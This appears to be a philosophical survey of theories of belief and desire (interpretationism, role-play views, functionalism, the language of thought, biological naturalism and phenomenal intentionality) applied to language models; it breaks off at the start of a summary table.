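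We need more behaviour to choose between these two interpretations. If the user asks where the bishop is and the chatbot answers "c4", the second interpretation becomes less plausible. Suppose the user then sets up the same position, explains that his daughter is learning to play, and asks the chatbot to let her win. If the chatbot passes up the checkmate, the simplest explanation is that its desire has changed but its belief about the bishop hasn't. That belief helps to explain why the chatbot made the capture in the first game and why it didn't in the second.

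Sometimes no single belief fits everything the chatbot does. For example, it may try to move a knight that it lost ten moves ago, as if it believed the knight were still on the board, yet list the remaining pieces correctly when asked.

Stalnaker acknowledged a well-known difficulty with his account, which identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. In chess, the rules and the position determine whether White can force a win, so the answer is the same in every possible world with those rules and that position. On this account, a player who knows the rules and the position would already believe the right answer, but in difficult positions real players don't.

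### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They are not functionalists, and they don't commit themselves to any theory of what beliefs are. But like interpretationists, they start from what anyone can observe. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, it understands the question and answers that it is Paris. They then argue from one capacity to the next:

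1. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs about it.
3. Anything that answers questions performs actions, and so has intentions.
4. Anything that has intentions has the goal of carrying them out.
5. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to suit the questions, can reason.

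A sceptic will object that the starting point assumes part of what is in dispute, namely that ChatGPT answers anything when it produces text that would certainly be an answer if a person had written it. Cappelen and Dever reply that we recognise other people's minds without examining their neurons or first settling on a theory of mind, and they ask why language models should be different. One possible answer is that we know other people are built like us. An objection based on ChatGPT's mistakes is weaker, since young children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that children have no beliefs.

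Someone chatting with Block's machine would observe just what a user of ChatGPT observes, and could draw the same conclusions. Cappelen and Dever treat each step as a reasonable inference that strong contrary evidence could defeat, so they could perhaps argue that discovering a giant table of replies would be such evidence. But they also say that their answers don't depend on any details of ChatGPT's inner workings, so it is hard to see how they could count the table as evidence against the inference.

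### Names that a model has just invented

Lederman and Mahowald start from the opposite hypothesis, that language models are like libraries or photocopiers and only pass on what people have written. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because the original did. They argue that even a new sentence from a language model can get its meaning this way. The model takes its words from texts in which they already had meaning, and it reliably combines them into intelligible sentences because those texts were intelligible. So a model could write meaningful new sentences without having beliefs.

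New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe the person's life. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if GPT-4 did the task properly, nobody in the training data had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald think models could also draw a picture with typed characters and name its parts, so the things named would be new too.

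On a standard theory, which comes from Saul Kripke, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something by it. If GPT-4 has no intentions, a human being presumably has to supply one. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training. Models without this training can probably invent names as well.
- The developers. The maker of a precise thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including readings that nobody has thought of. But one team might build a model as a chatbot while another builds the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.
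- The user who wrote the prompt. A random process could have produced the same prompt.
- The reader. A sentence that the wind happened to blow into the sand would then be meaningful too, since people could read it. A more careful version requires that readers can learn something from the text. But suppose a species of frog croaked something that sounded like "rain" only on nights before rain. People could learn from the croak, although the frog would not be speaking English.

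If the model itself has intentions, none of this is needed to explain how the names it invents can refer to things. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. It isn't strong evidence, because it depends on intuitions about unusual cases, and they have some sympathy with the view that the invented names don't refer to anything.

Their more general case relies on three criteria for a good explanation: accuracy, a wide range of application and ease of use. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is easy to use but predicts almost nothing, since we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. Suppose we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it goes on to say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation in terms of its weights would be more accurate but practically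 useless for prediction. We can predict what the model says much more easily by supposing that it believes what we told it and has some general beliefs about professors.

The method can work even when a model makes things up. If the model claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if it constantly contradicted itself about Lu, we would have no reason to ascribe beliefs about Lu to it. If it did so on every subject, interpretationists would conclude that it has no beliefs.

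### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish adopts Dennett's approach because he wants to give language models the benefit of the doubt, but he ends up crediting them with very few desires. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a fan called Sally who wanted to visit the town where her favourite author was married should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. In another trial it said Paris, but he still concludes that the model has millions of beliefs of this kind.

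When people answer a question, they usually want to inform or help someone. Frankish sees no reason to ascribe such desires to a language model, because it has no needs that communication could meet. He suggests that its only basic desire is to play what he calls the chat game, which requires replies that are cooperative by human standards, and that any other desires serve this one. On this view, models do not assert, advise or warn. They are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have plenty of beliefs but hardly any desires.

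The same reasoning might seem to apply to people, since we could also treat their conversation as a game. Frankish replies that what people say is connected with a vast range of other things they do, and we can't make sense of all that without ascribing many desires. So his verdict on chatbots depends on how little they can do. Some language models now also edit files, run programs and search the web. If we can predict which files a model will open by assuming that it wants to fix a certain bug, we have a reason to ascribe that desire. Frankish could say that fixing the bug is just a move in a larger game, but the game then explains less and less of what the model does. He could also insist that a model has no needs, but that concerns where desires come from, and it is not obvious why it should matter to someone who ascribes desires because doing so helps predict behaviour.

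### Degrees of belief-likeness, and quasi-beliefs

The first of three views of language models that Shevlin (2026) compares in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* is that they are mindless machines, because matrix multiplication or next-token prediction fully explains what they do. Shevlin replies, following Marr, that an explanation at one level need not exclude explanations at others, since we can also describe people in terms of neurons without denying that they have minds. He grants that some mental concepts are "deep", meaning that they apply only where a particular kind of mechanism is at work. For example, people with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery but do well at rotating objects in their heads, and we say that they do this without imagery rather than with another kind of imagery. Shevlin takes belief and desire to be "shallow" concepts, which depend much less on the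 mechanism. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly argues that we can ascribe mental states to animals without assuming that these states work exactly as ours do.

On the second view, language models only play roles. The third view, which attracts Shevlin most, is that they are "minimal cognitive agents" that have beliefs and desires to some degree. He suggests treating belief as varying along several dimensions, such as how well it responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other beliefs. Human beliefs already differ in these ways. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a relative, but they often fail to draw the obvious consequences. A belief that a model forms during a conversation usually disappears when the conversation ends, and no emotion goes with it. But a model's belief-like states cover nearly every subject people write about, whereas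 those of a chess computer concern only chess.

Shevlin leaves aside what it takes for a state to have content in a demanding sense, so his case for minimal agents is incomplete for anyone who thinks beliefs must have such content.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief that P if we can interpret its behaviour, by suitable standards, as that of something that believes P. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. An interpretationist would say that quasi-beliefs are beliefs, but Chalmers leaves this open and notes that most philosophers don't think the right behaviour is enough for belief. A programmer can therefore ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux without first settling what belief is. That quasi-belief may affect the code the model writes.

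Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that too many things count as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Chalmers himself says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout. Congdon adds that ELIZA could count as quasi-desiring to know more about its user. Chalmers introduced quasi-beliefs to postpone the question of what distinguishes minds from other things, so this is not a serious objection to his use of them.

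### The model and the character it plays

Murray Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role play with large language models* (2023), suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. They describe a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says that it has thought of an object. When the user gives up, the chatbot names one, but if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A person would have had one particular object in mind. On their account, the model maintains many possible characters, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. Similarly, *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes the model as starting without a commitment to any particular set of beliefs. The text so far limits what a hypothetical author of that text could believe, desire and intend.

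If this is right, the belief about Balzac may belong to a helpful assistant that the model portrays, much as Hamlet's beliefs belong to Hamlet rather than the actor. Congdon points out that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse immediately when we tell it to act as a villain. He thinks something so easily reversed is a context-dependent prediction rather than a psychological state.

The chess example suggests that some of these reversals are smaller than they look. A chatbot that loses to a child on purpose still has to keep track of where the pieces are, and one that plays a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid telling it. In these cases we can suppose that the instruction changed the model's desires but not its beliefs. This explanation doesn't work when a model plays a sincere believer in a flat earth, because the character's beliefs change too.

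Shevlin replies differently, arguing that role-play normally requires a player. We can predict how an improvised character will behave because an actor with real beliefs and intentions is working out what the character would do. If a language model has no mental states, something else has to explain why treating it as a character works so well. Shevlin considers whether models just combine pieces of human writing, as in the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse, where each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of it. He finds this plausible for early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but less so for recent assistants, which keep up a consistent personality while they take in new information and work with other agents. This challenges the role-play view but doesn't refute it, since training might produce a consistent performance without a performer.

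Keeling and Street accept that users talk to a character and argue that the character has a mind. When Roberta, who is kind, plays a ruthless queen in *Dungeons and Dragons*, her fellow player Callum has to predict the queen's next move from what the queen wants, since Roberta's own wishes would mislead him. So by interpretationist standards, the queen has beliefs and desires that differ from Roberta's. Keeling and Street say that the queen exists in an imaginative workspace that both players' brains sustain. They think a user and a language model jointly sustain the character of the assistant in the same way.

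Keeling and Street argue that this view doesn't imply that Frodo Baggins has a mind, because Tolkien's text is fixed and nothing can answer a reader who asks what Frodo would do in a new situation. They also consider Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. The castaway himself supplies Wilson's replies, whereas a chatbot's character can refuse a request or say something the user didn't expect.

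These replies distinguish the queen from Frodo and Wilson, but Keeling and Street do not defend interpretationism itself. If interpretationism implies that the queen has a mind of her own, some readers will take that as a good reason to reject it. We can also explain everything the queen does by saying that Roberta believes a ruthless queen would act that way and intends to play her convincingly. This second interpretation has the advantage of also helping us predict when Roberta will stop for dinner. Whether a language model has anything that corresponds to Roberta depends on how much of its behaviour stays the same from one character to the next. Chalmers identifies the speaker with a virtual entity that belongs to a single conversation, rather than with the model as a whole, and ascribes quasi-beliefs to that entity.

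### Thermostats and Block's machine

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism implies that too many artificial systems have mental states. The usual example is the thermostat. Dennett accepts that it can be useful to treat a thermostat as wanting to maintain a certain state and acting when it believes that the state is wrong. But he thinks we should not credit it with beliefs about rooms or temperatures, because it can't tell those apart from anything else. Frankish explains that it believes at most that something is too much of something. One might also argue from parsimony that a thermostat has no beliefs, since we can predict its behaviour from its design. Dennett sees no principled place to draw such a line, so he prefers a continuum with the thermostat near the bottom.

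Block's machine is a harder case than ELIZA. Lederman and Mahowald deny that ELIZA has beliefs, even if it fools someone for an hour, because treating it as a lookup table lets us predict its mistakes. But Block's machine makes no mistakes that his Aunt Bertha wouldn't make. Her beliefs and desires are a good guide to what it will say, and nobody could predict this by searching its stored conversations. The machine also seems to meet Dennett's criterion for a real pattern, because "whatever Aunt Bertha might say" describes those conversations far more briefly than a list of them would.

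Dennett cannot exclude Block's machine on purely behavioural grounds. He might reply that the beliefs are really those of the programmers, but the machine could have come into existence by accident, without any programmers. He could also say that nobody can build it, but Block's answer to that applies here too, since interpretationism is meant to be an account of what it is to have a belief. Requiring the machine to produce its replies by a more efficient method, as Dennett once suggested for intelligence, would rule it out, but then behaviour would no longer settle the question. Dennett could instead accept that the machine has beliefs, which would fit his general attitude. In a passage that Shevlin quotes, he is happy to accept "the price of a few recalcitrant intuitions" for a more general theory.

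### How human the behaviour has to be

Interpretationists don't require a system to be like humans on the inside. Lederman and Mahowald count this in the view's favour, because ancient people were right to ascribe beliefs to one another even though they were badly wrong about how bodies work. On this view, aliens with a completely different internal structure could also have beliefs.

On these theories, a system must be a good deal like a human in its pattern of behaviour. It must usually do what makes sense given what it believes and wants, and its beliefs must be coherent enough for an interpreter to rely on them. It doesn't need human tastes, emotions or typical human errors. Shevlin imagines aliens who feel nothing like hunger or pain, and thinks we would still need some notion of belief and desire to understand their complex behaviour. Davidson also requires believers to have a language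 and to agree with the interpreter about most obvious things. A language model trained on human writing might meet Davidson's standard more easily than an intelligent alien would, at least in conversation.

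## Theories that require a certain inner organisation, and how human it must be

Theories that set conditions on a system's inner workings can exclude Block's lookup machine, which interpretationists struggle to do. These conditions range from a few causal connections, which a computer could easily have, to living brain tissue.

### Defining belief by its role in everyday psychology

Functionalists keep the behaviourists' link between mental states and behaviour, but they let the definition of one mental state mention others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), for Blanca to want coffee is for her to be disposed to order some when it is on offer, unless she has a stronger desire to avoid it. This seems circular, since we would need desire to define belief and belief to define desire.

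Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, found a way out, which he explained with a detective story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes what each of them did. The guests then know what X did before they know who X is. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard turn out to be the only three people who fit the story, the guests have found X, Y and Z. Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind about inner states. A tiny version might run:

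1. Rain in front of open eyes causes the belief that it is raining.
2. Wearing a new suit causes the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief and the desire together cause the person to pick up an umbrella.
4. The belief causes the answer "yes" to the question "Is it raining?"

To get a definition, we replace the belief with x and the desire with y, and claim only that there are two such states (∃ means "there is"):

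∃x ∃y (rain in front of open eyes causes x, & wearing a new suit causes y, & x and y together cause picking up an umbrella, & x causes the answer "yes" to "Is it raining?")

This is a Ramsey sentence, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. On this tiny theory, people believe that it is raining if they have two states related in this way and are in the first. The definition no longer contains the words "belief" and "desire", so it isn't circular. A serious version would include everything people take for granted about how beliefs, desires, perception and action work, and would define all these states at once.

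A lookup table could store "umbrella" for rain plus a new suit, and "yes" for rain plus the question. It would behave just as the tiny theory predicts but lack the right organisation, because someone could delete either entry without affecting the other. In a person, one state helps cause both the umbrella and the answer, so removing that state would affect both.

For Lewis, only empirical research can tell us what plays the part of x, and it may be one thing in people and another in Martians or computers. *AI Wellbeing* applies his theory to characters in Smallville, a simulated town. A program stores each character's observations, goals and plans as English sentences in a file, and a language model reads the most important ones to plan the character's next day. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked them what activities they would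 like, and used their answers in its plans. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that such characters seem to have beliefs and desires on Lewis's theory, because their designers made the stored sentences work the way everyday psychology describes.

A language model without such files has no ready-made candidates for x and y, so researchers must look for them among its activations. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues from such studies that models have internal states with the same causal roles as human concepts. She adds that more work is needed to find out how similar their processing is to human thought. This qualification matters because a serious Ramsey sentence has many clauses, and a state could satisfy a few of them without satisfying most.

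### Too many minds or too few

Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, thinks that definitions based on everyday psychology admit too much. He calls a theory liberal if it ascribes mental states to things that don't have them, and chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that do. One early form of functionalism described a mind by means of a table like this one, for a machine that sells Cokes for a dime:

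| Coin inserted | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes to state 2 | Gives a Coke, goes to state 1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, stays in state 1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to state 1 |

The table relates the two states to coins, Cokes and each other, but does not specify what the states are made of. Nobody thinks that a Coke machine in state 1 wants a dime. But some functionalists held that a vastly larger table describes each person, and that a person's mental states are states in that table.

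Block imagines a body like yours with a hollow head full of little men. Lights show which signals are coming in from the senses, buttons send signals to the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. Each man handles one cell of the machine table that describes you. For example, one man waits until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. In another version, a billion people in China do the same work by radio for an hour. The system has the organisation the table requires, but Block doubts that it has a mind.

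Block's doubt is mainly about conscious experience, and he treats beliefs differently. He finds it conceivable that two people could have the same functional organisation even though red things look to one as green things look to the other. But if one person believes P and not Q, while the other believes Q and not P, he finds it hard to see how their organisation could be the same, because they should act differently in some circumstances. He also considers a version in which the little men carry out the processes that scientific psychology finds in people, such as fetching items from a list and comparing them. He sees good reason to say that this system has propositional attitudes and can remember things. So for Block, a system can have beliefs even if its parts understand nothing about what the whole is doing.

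The version with the list-searching men satisfies psychofunctionalism, which takes the roles of mental states from the science of human cognition instead of common sense. Psychofunctionalism is a stricter theory because scientists find many things that common sense leaves out.

Block prefers psychofunctionalism to the everyday version, but he thinks it makes the opposite mistake. His film-making Martians might use little memory and rely on computation, whereas people do the reverse. Psychofunctionalism would then imply that the Martians have no beliefs, however much they seemed to learn from our journals. *AI Wellbeing* grants that psychofunctionalists may, for a similar reason, deny that the residents of Smallville have beliefs.

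One way out would be a universal psychology, with laws that hold for every creature that has a mind. But psychologists would first have to decide which creatures to study, and they might need a theory of mind to do that. Block notes that other sciences have started from intuitive examples and refined them later, but says we can't know whether this would work for minds. For example, whether the laws fit language models may depend on whether psychologists counted them among the creatures with minds at the start.

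Block finds the same dilemma in the description of inputs and outputs. A definition in terms of arms and legs excludes intelligent snakes, and one in terms of nerve signals excludes every machine. If the definition requires only some inputs and outputs, a rich hobbyist could meet it by taking over the economy of Bolivia and arranging its debits and credits to match the organisation of his own mind. Block is certain that the economy would not then have mental states. He does not think a physical description of intermediate detail would work either. A badly burned person might communicate by thinking exciting and dull thoughts, which electrodes would pick up as the dots and dashes of Morse code. The brain would then be part of the output device, so if no physical description fits all possible brains, none fits all possible outputs. Block presents this as a challenge to functionalists, not a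 conclusive refutation.

Some functionalists would answer that a little vagueness about borderline cases is acceptable. A language model takes in and produces text, as people often do, so it is a much less strange candidate than the economy of Bolivia. But its inputs and outputs don't settle how closely its inner organisation has to match ours.

### How coarse a description has to be

The grain of a functional description is the amount of detail it includes. On a coarse description, a memory is something that stores information and makes it available later. A finer one might add that memories fade, or that people recall the last items on a list better than those in the middle. A description that includes the timing of individual nerve signals is finer still. Each added detail excludes some systems that met the previous description.

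Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that functionalists have to choose a coarse grain, with consequences that few of them would accept. His argument, which Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, sets out in detail, builds on an example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers claim that the entry in the notebook does the same job for Otto as a stored belief does for Inga, and that Otto therefore already believed, before he looked, that the museum is on 53rd Street. Sprevak argues as follows:

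1. A Martian could have beliefs even if it stored information inside its head as ink marks.
2. So the functional role of belief has to be coarse enough for ink marks to play it.
3. The ink marks in Otto's notebook then play that role too.
4. It makes no difference that they are outside his head, because functionalists care about what a state does and not about where it is.
5. So if functionalism is true, part of Otto's belief is in his notebook.

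Sprevak thinks the argument applies to more than notebooks. Suppose a computer contains a program that calculates dates in the Mayan calendar 5,000 years ahead, and its owner has never used the program or even heard of it. A Martian could be born with the same algorithm in its head and never use it. If the algorithm counts as one of the Martian's mental processes, then the program counts as one of the owner's. Sprevak finds this conclusion absurd and takes it as a reason to reject functionalism.

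If he is right, functionalism supports the case for machine minds less than it seems to. A description of belief coarse enough to apply to a Martian may well apply to a language model, but it may also apply to the folder of documents that the model searches. We would therefore learn little about the model from hearing that it has beliefs in this sense.

Michael Wheeler's objection, which Drayson also reports, is about the Martian with the calendar. Functionalists want to allow that a physically different creature could have a mind like ours, but it doesn't follow that every process inside such a creature's head is mental.

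Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, objects to how Clark and Sprevak use Martians. Whenever a critic points out a difference between Otto and Inga, Clark imagines a Martian who differs from us in just that respect and still has beliefs. Wadham argues that this shows no single feature is necessary, but some combination of the features might be. Wadham compares someone who insists that a drumstick is a pen. The person can answer each objection separately, by pointing out that a broken pen can't write either and that some pens don't look like pens, but these answers don't make the drumstick a pen.

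On Wadham's view, the everyday concept of belief works in a similar way. Beliefs typically guide action, respond to evidence and don't change at will. A state can lack one of these features and still be a belief, but it probably isn't one if it lacks nearly all of them, and there may be no definite answer for cases in between. Someone defending the view that language models have beliefs could easily make the same mistake, by pointing out that blind people have beliefs without seeing, that people with amnesia have beliefs although they forget conversations, and that paralysed people have beliefs although they can't move. These examples are correct, but they don't show that something with none of these abilities has beliefs.

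### Mental states that are not beliefs

Shea (2018), in *Functionalist Interrelations Amongst Human Psychological States Inter Se, ditto for Martians*, rejects Sprevak's second step. He distinguishes between what it takes to be a psychological state at all and what it takes to be a particular kind of state, such as a belief. Functionalists define belief, desire, perception and intention partly by their relations to one another. A Martian with a very different organisation could have its own set of psychological states, related in other ways. It would have a mind, but its states might not be beliefs, desires or intentions.

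This lets functionalists include finer details in their account of human belief without denying that Martians have minds. They can say, for example, that people form beliefs through deliberate judgement, or that human beliefs are directly available to consciousness. It also gives them a way to deny that the entries in Otto's notebook are beliefs, since the entries may not be related to his other mental states in the way that human beliefs are, and they aren't related to any Martian states at all.

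On Shea's distinction, a network's internal states might form a psychological system without any of them being a belief in the human sense. Block had already suggested something similar, that a psychology of many worlds might need whole families of "belieflike" and "desirelike" concepts. The problem of grain remains, however, because we still need an account of what makes a set of states psychological, and it has to count the Martian's states as psychological but not those of the Bolivian economy.

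The importance of the word "belief" may also depend on what someone wants to know about a network. Suppose a state inside a network stores the information that a file is missing, changes when the file turns up, and combines with the network's current task to determine what it does next. Someone who wants to predict the network will treat this state as a belief whether or not it is fine-grained enough to count as a human one. The finer differences matter a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the network forgets, doubts or deceives itself as people do.

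### The case that a different mechanism makes a different state

Some philosophers think that physical differences should decide what kind of state something is. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Jaegwon Kim used the example of jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. We learn little about nephrite by testing a thousand pieces of jadeite, so "jade" isn't a good scientific category. In Kim's view, a mental category that covers states with quite different physical bases has the same defect. If so, grouping a network's states with human beliefs would encourage people to apply findings about humans to networks, where they may not hold.

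Wadham reports a related point by Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who noted that human memory has several quirks that Otto's notebook lacks. People recall the last items on a list especially well, recognise or recall an item more easily after encountering a related one (priming), and remember words better if they came up with the words themselves. A psychologist looking for general laws of memory would have no use for a category that included notebooks. Clark replied that it would be extreme "anthropocentrism and neurocentrism" to deny that an alien remembers things just because its memory lacks these quirks.

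Both sides have a point, because some psychological generalisations apply to more kinds of creature than others. Anyone who wants the keys and believes they are in the car will tend to go to the car, and this holds for a wide range of possible creatures, however their memories work. The recency effect, the tendency to recall the last items in a list better than those in the middle, holds for people and perhaps some other animals. If a network has beliefs in a coarse sense that leaves open how its memory works, we should expect it to act on its beliefs and desires in this way, but we need separate evidence about whether it shows the recency effect.

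Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against assuming that a model's method lacks generality because it differs from the human one, even when the model does as well as people or better. They call this mechanistic chauvinism. They say that a model that learns a general algorithm for addition is competent at addition even if people use a different algorithm, whereas a model with a giant table of stored sums is not. The transformer that adds by rotating through angles is a real example of an unfamiliar method that works on new pairs of numbers.

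A critic might answer that we have to measure language models against ourselves, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start there. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea of an "investigative kind", in which researchers use a human capacity, such as memory, as a template for what to look for, but don't treat its features as necessary conditions. What the researchers find can then change their idea of the capacity. Millière and Rathkopf expect that research on language models may end with new categories designed to explain machines, which would fit well with what Shea says about Martians.

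Their argument works better for addition than for belief. We agree on what counts as success at addition, so we can recognise a strange method as a way of adding. We have no comparable standard for belief, apart from the theories in dispute. They also object that if a definition of a capacity mentions its biological material, machines lack the capacity by definition, and experiments become pointless. That is a good reason for researchers to avoid such a definition, but it doesn't show that the definition is false. Diamond, for example, is correctly defined as a form of carbon, even though this rules out glass before any experiment.

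### Sentences in the head

Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism requires thoughts to have a particular format. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that people think in an inner code that resembles a language. A thought is a sentence in this code, made of parts that the brain can reuse in other thoughts. To believe that the dog chased the cat is to store an inner sentence with that meaning in a way that makes it work as a belief. The same sentence would work as a desire if the system used it differently. Mental processes respond to the structure of these sentences, much as a computer program can derive "P" from "P and Q" whatever P and Q mean. Fodor's theory doesn't require nerve cells, so a conventional computer could satisfy it.

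*AI Wellbeing* applies Fodor's 1987 conditions, under which a system has beliefs and desires if it has states that can be true or false (or satisfied or unsatisfied), have causal powers, and mostly fit the generalisations of everyday psychology. The residents of Smallville seem to meet these conditions, with English as their language of thought. But the sentences in their files get their meaning from English speakers, as sentences in an encyclopedia do. The language model that reads the files is also a neural network, so explaining how the sentences lead to actions requires asking whether the network's own processing is sensitive to their structure.

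Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had raised that question about all neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They started from what they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is what we should expect if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. A network might instead have one unit for each thought, and training could then give it the first without the second. They concluded that supporters of neural networks faced a dilemma:

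- If a network's representations have no parts of this kind, the network can't explain why human thought is systematic.
- If they do have such parts, and the network's processes respond to them, the network is only a way of building a classical symbol system, just as a computer's circuits are a way of running its programs. It then adds nothing to the psychological theory.

The dilemma concerns what networks can contribute to explaining human thought, not whether any network can have beliefs. A network of the second sort would have a language of thought, so Fodor's theory would count in favour of its having beliefs.

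Paul Smolensky replied that a network can represent structure without having separate parts for the words. In his method, one list of numbers stands for a person and another for a role, and the network multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second. Let John be (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the role of lover (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one (0.8, −0.6). If John loves the girl, the two grids of products are:

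John as lover: (0.6, 0.8) over (1.2, 1.6)

The girl as loved one: (2.4, −1.8) over (0.8, −0.6)

Adding them gives (3, −1) over (2, 1). No number in the total belongs to John alone, but the network can still recover him. It multiplies each row by the role of lover and adds up the results:

3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

This gives (1, 2), which is John. Doing the same with the other role gives (3, 1), which is the girl. If the girl loves John instead, the total is a different grid, with rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4).

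Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the representation of John is not actually present in the total as a part, so it can't cause anything as a part, and that nothing about networks in general forces them to represent things this way. The two sides disagree partly about what needs explaining. Fodor and his colleagues wanted a design that guarantees systematic thought. A trained network might become systematic because its training data rewarded this, and experiments can test for it by checking whether the network applies familiar words and rules in new combinations. The results would tell us about its behaviour and organisation, but someone who insists on literal inner sentences would also want to know how the network stores what it recombines.

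### Living matter

On Searle's own theory, biological naturalism, brains cause intentional states in roughly the way stomachs cause digestion. Searle thinks a computer simulation of a brain, however detailed, doesn't understand anything, just as a simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. On his view, another material could support intentional states if it had the same relevant causal powers as the brain.

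The comparison with rain assumes that thinking is like getting wet, which a simulation can't make happen. But a simulation of a calculator does calculate, and functionalists hold that belief is more like calculation. Searle's reply relies on the Chinese room argument, so the weaknesses of that argument also weaken his theory.

His theory also leaves open which powers of the brain matter. One of Block's stories suggests that some physical differences don't matter. In a distant part of the universe, tiny people build spaceships the size of electrons and protons, and fly them so that the ships behave just like our particles. You move there and eat the local food, and after a few years your body consists mainly of these ships. Block thinks that you would go on thinking and feeling as before, because the electrochemistry of your nerve cells would be unchanged. If he is right, the powers that matter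 lie at the level of chemistry or higher, perhaps in the organisation of whole networks of cells, where functionalists would look for them.

In a commentary on Searle's 1980 article, Pylyshyn imagined doctors replacing a person's brain cells one by one with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. The person would probably go on talking as before, but on Searle's view their words would at some point stop meaning anything to them. Pylyshyn found this hard to accept, since nobody, including the person, would notice any change. Searle could reply that whether anyone would notice is a question about behaviour. But until his theory identifies the powers that go missing, we can't tell when they would disappear or check whether a chip has them.

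### Content that depends on consciousness

Supporters of phenomenal intentionality hold that original intentionality comes from conscious experience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, for example, argued in 2002 that thoughts as well as sensations have an experienced character, which at least partly fixes what they are about. Galen Strawson gives the example of two men listening to the news in French, only one of whom knows the language. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ because one of them understands.

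Another argument starts from a puzzle of W. V. Quine's. Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a collection of attached rabbit parts, and Quine argued that a person's behaviour can't settle which of the two their word refers to. Horgan and George Graham think that causal and functional facts can't settle it either, but that each of us plainly thinks about rabbits and not about parts. They conclude that conscious experience settles it. Critics can reply that it isn't obvious how an experience could pick out rabbits any better than a causal connection does, or that our thoughts are less definite than they seem.

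The most familiar difficulty is that people have beliefs while asleep. Searle holds that an unconscious state is intentional only if it could in principle become conscious. Uriah Kriegel suggests that unconscious states get their content from how an ideal interpreter would interpret them, so their intentionality is derived. On either account, a network that was never conscious would have no original intentionality. On Kriegel's account, its states could still have derived content, but they would be more like the coin detector's states than a person's conscious thoughts.

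Other theories connect consciousness with belief or desire more loosely. *AI Wellbeing* describes Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something involves dispositions to act, to think and to have certain experiences, so a system with only the dispositions to act and think would be a borderline believer. On a hedonic theory, desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system without feelings would have no desires. The paper objects that someone could act from a sense of duty without any pleasure, and that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs while unsure whether they were conscious.

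Block separates experience from belief, but he considers a case that makes them hard to separate. If the little men reproduce the psychology of someone with a headache, the system should believe it has a headache. If it feels nothing, that belief is false. Some philosophers hold that nobody can be wrong about being in pain, so they would have to say that the system either has the pain or lacks the belief. Block thinks people can be wrong about this, so he can accept that the system's belief is false.

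Phenomenal intentionality requires less likeness to humans than biological naturalism does in one respect, since a conscious creature could be made of anything and work in any way that supports consciousness. But it puts the beliefs of a network out of reach of any experiment that doesn't also bear on whether the network is conscious. The other theories leave more for researchers to look for:

| Theory | Likeness to humans that it requires | What would count as evidence in a network |
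|---|---|---|
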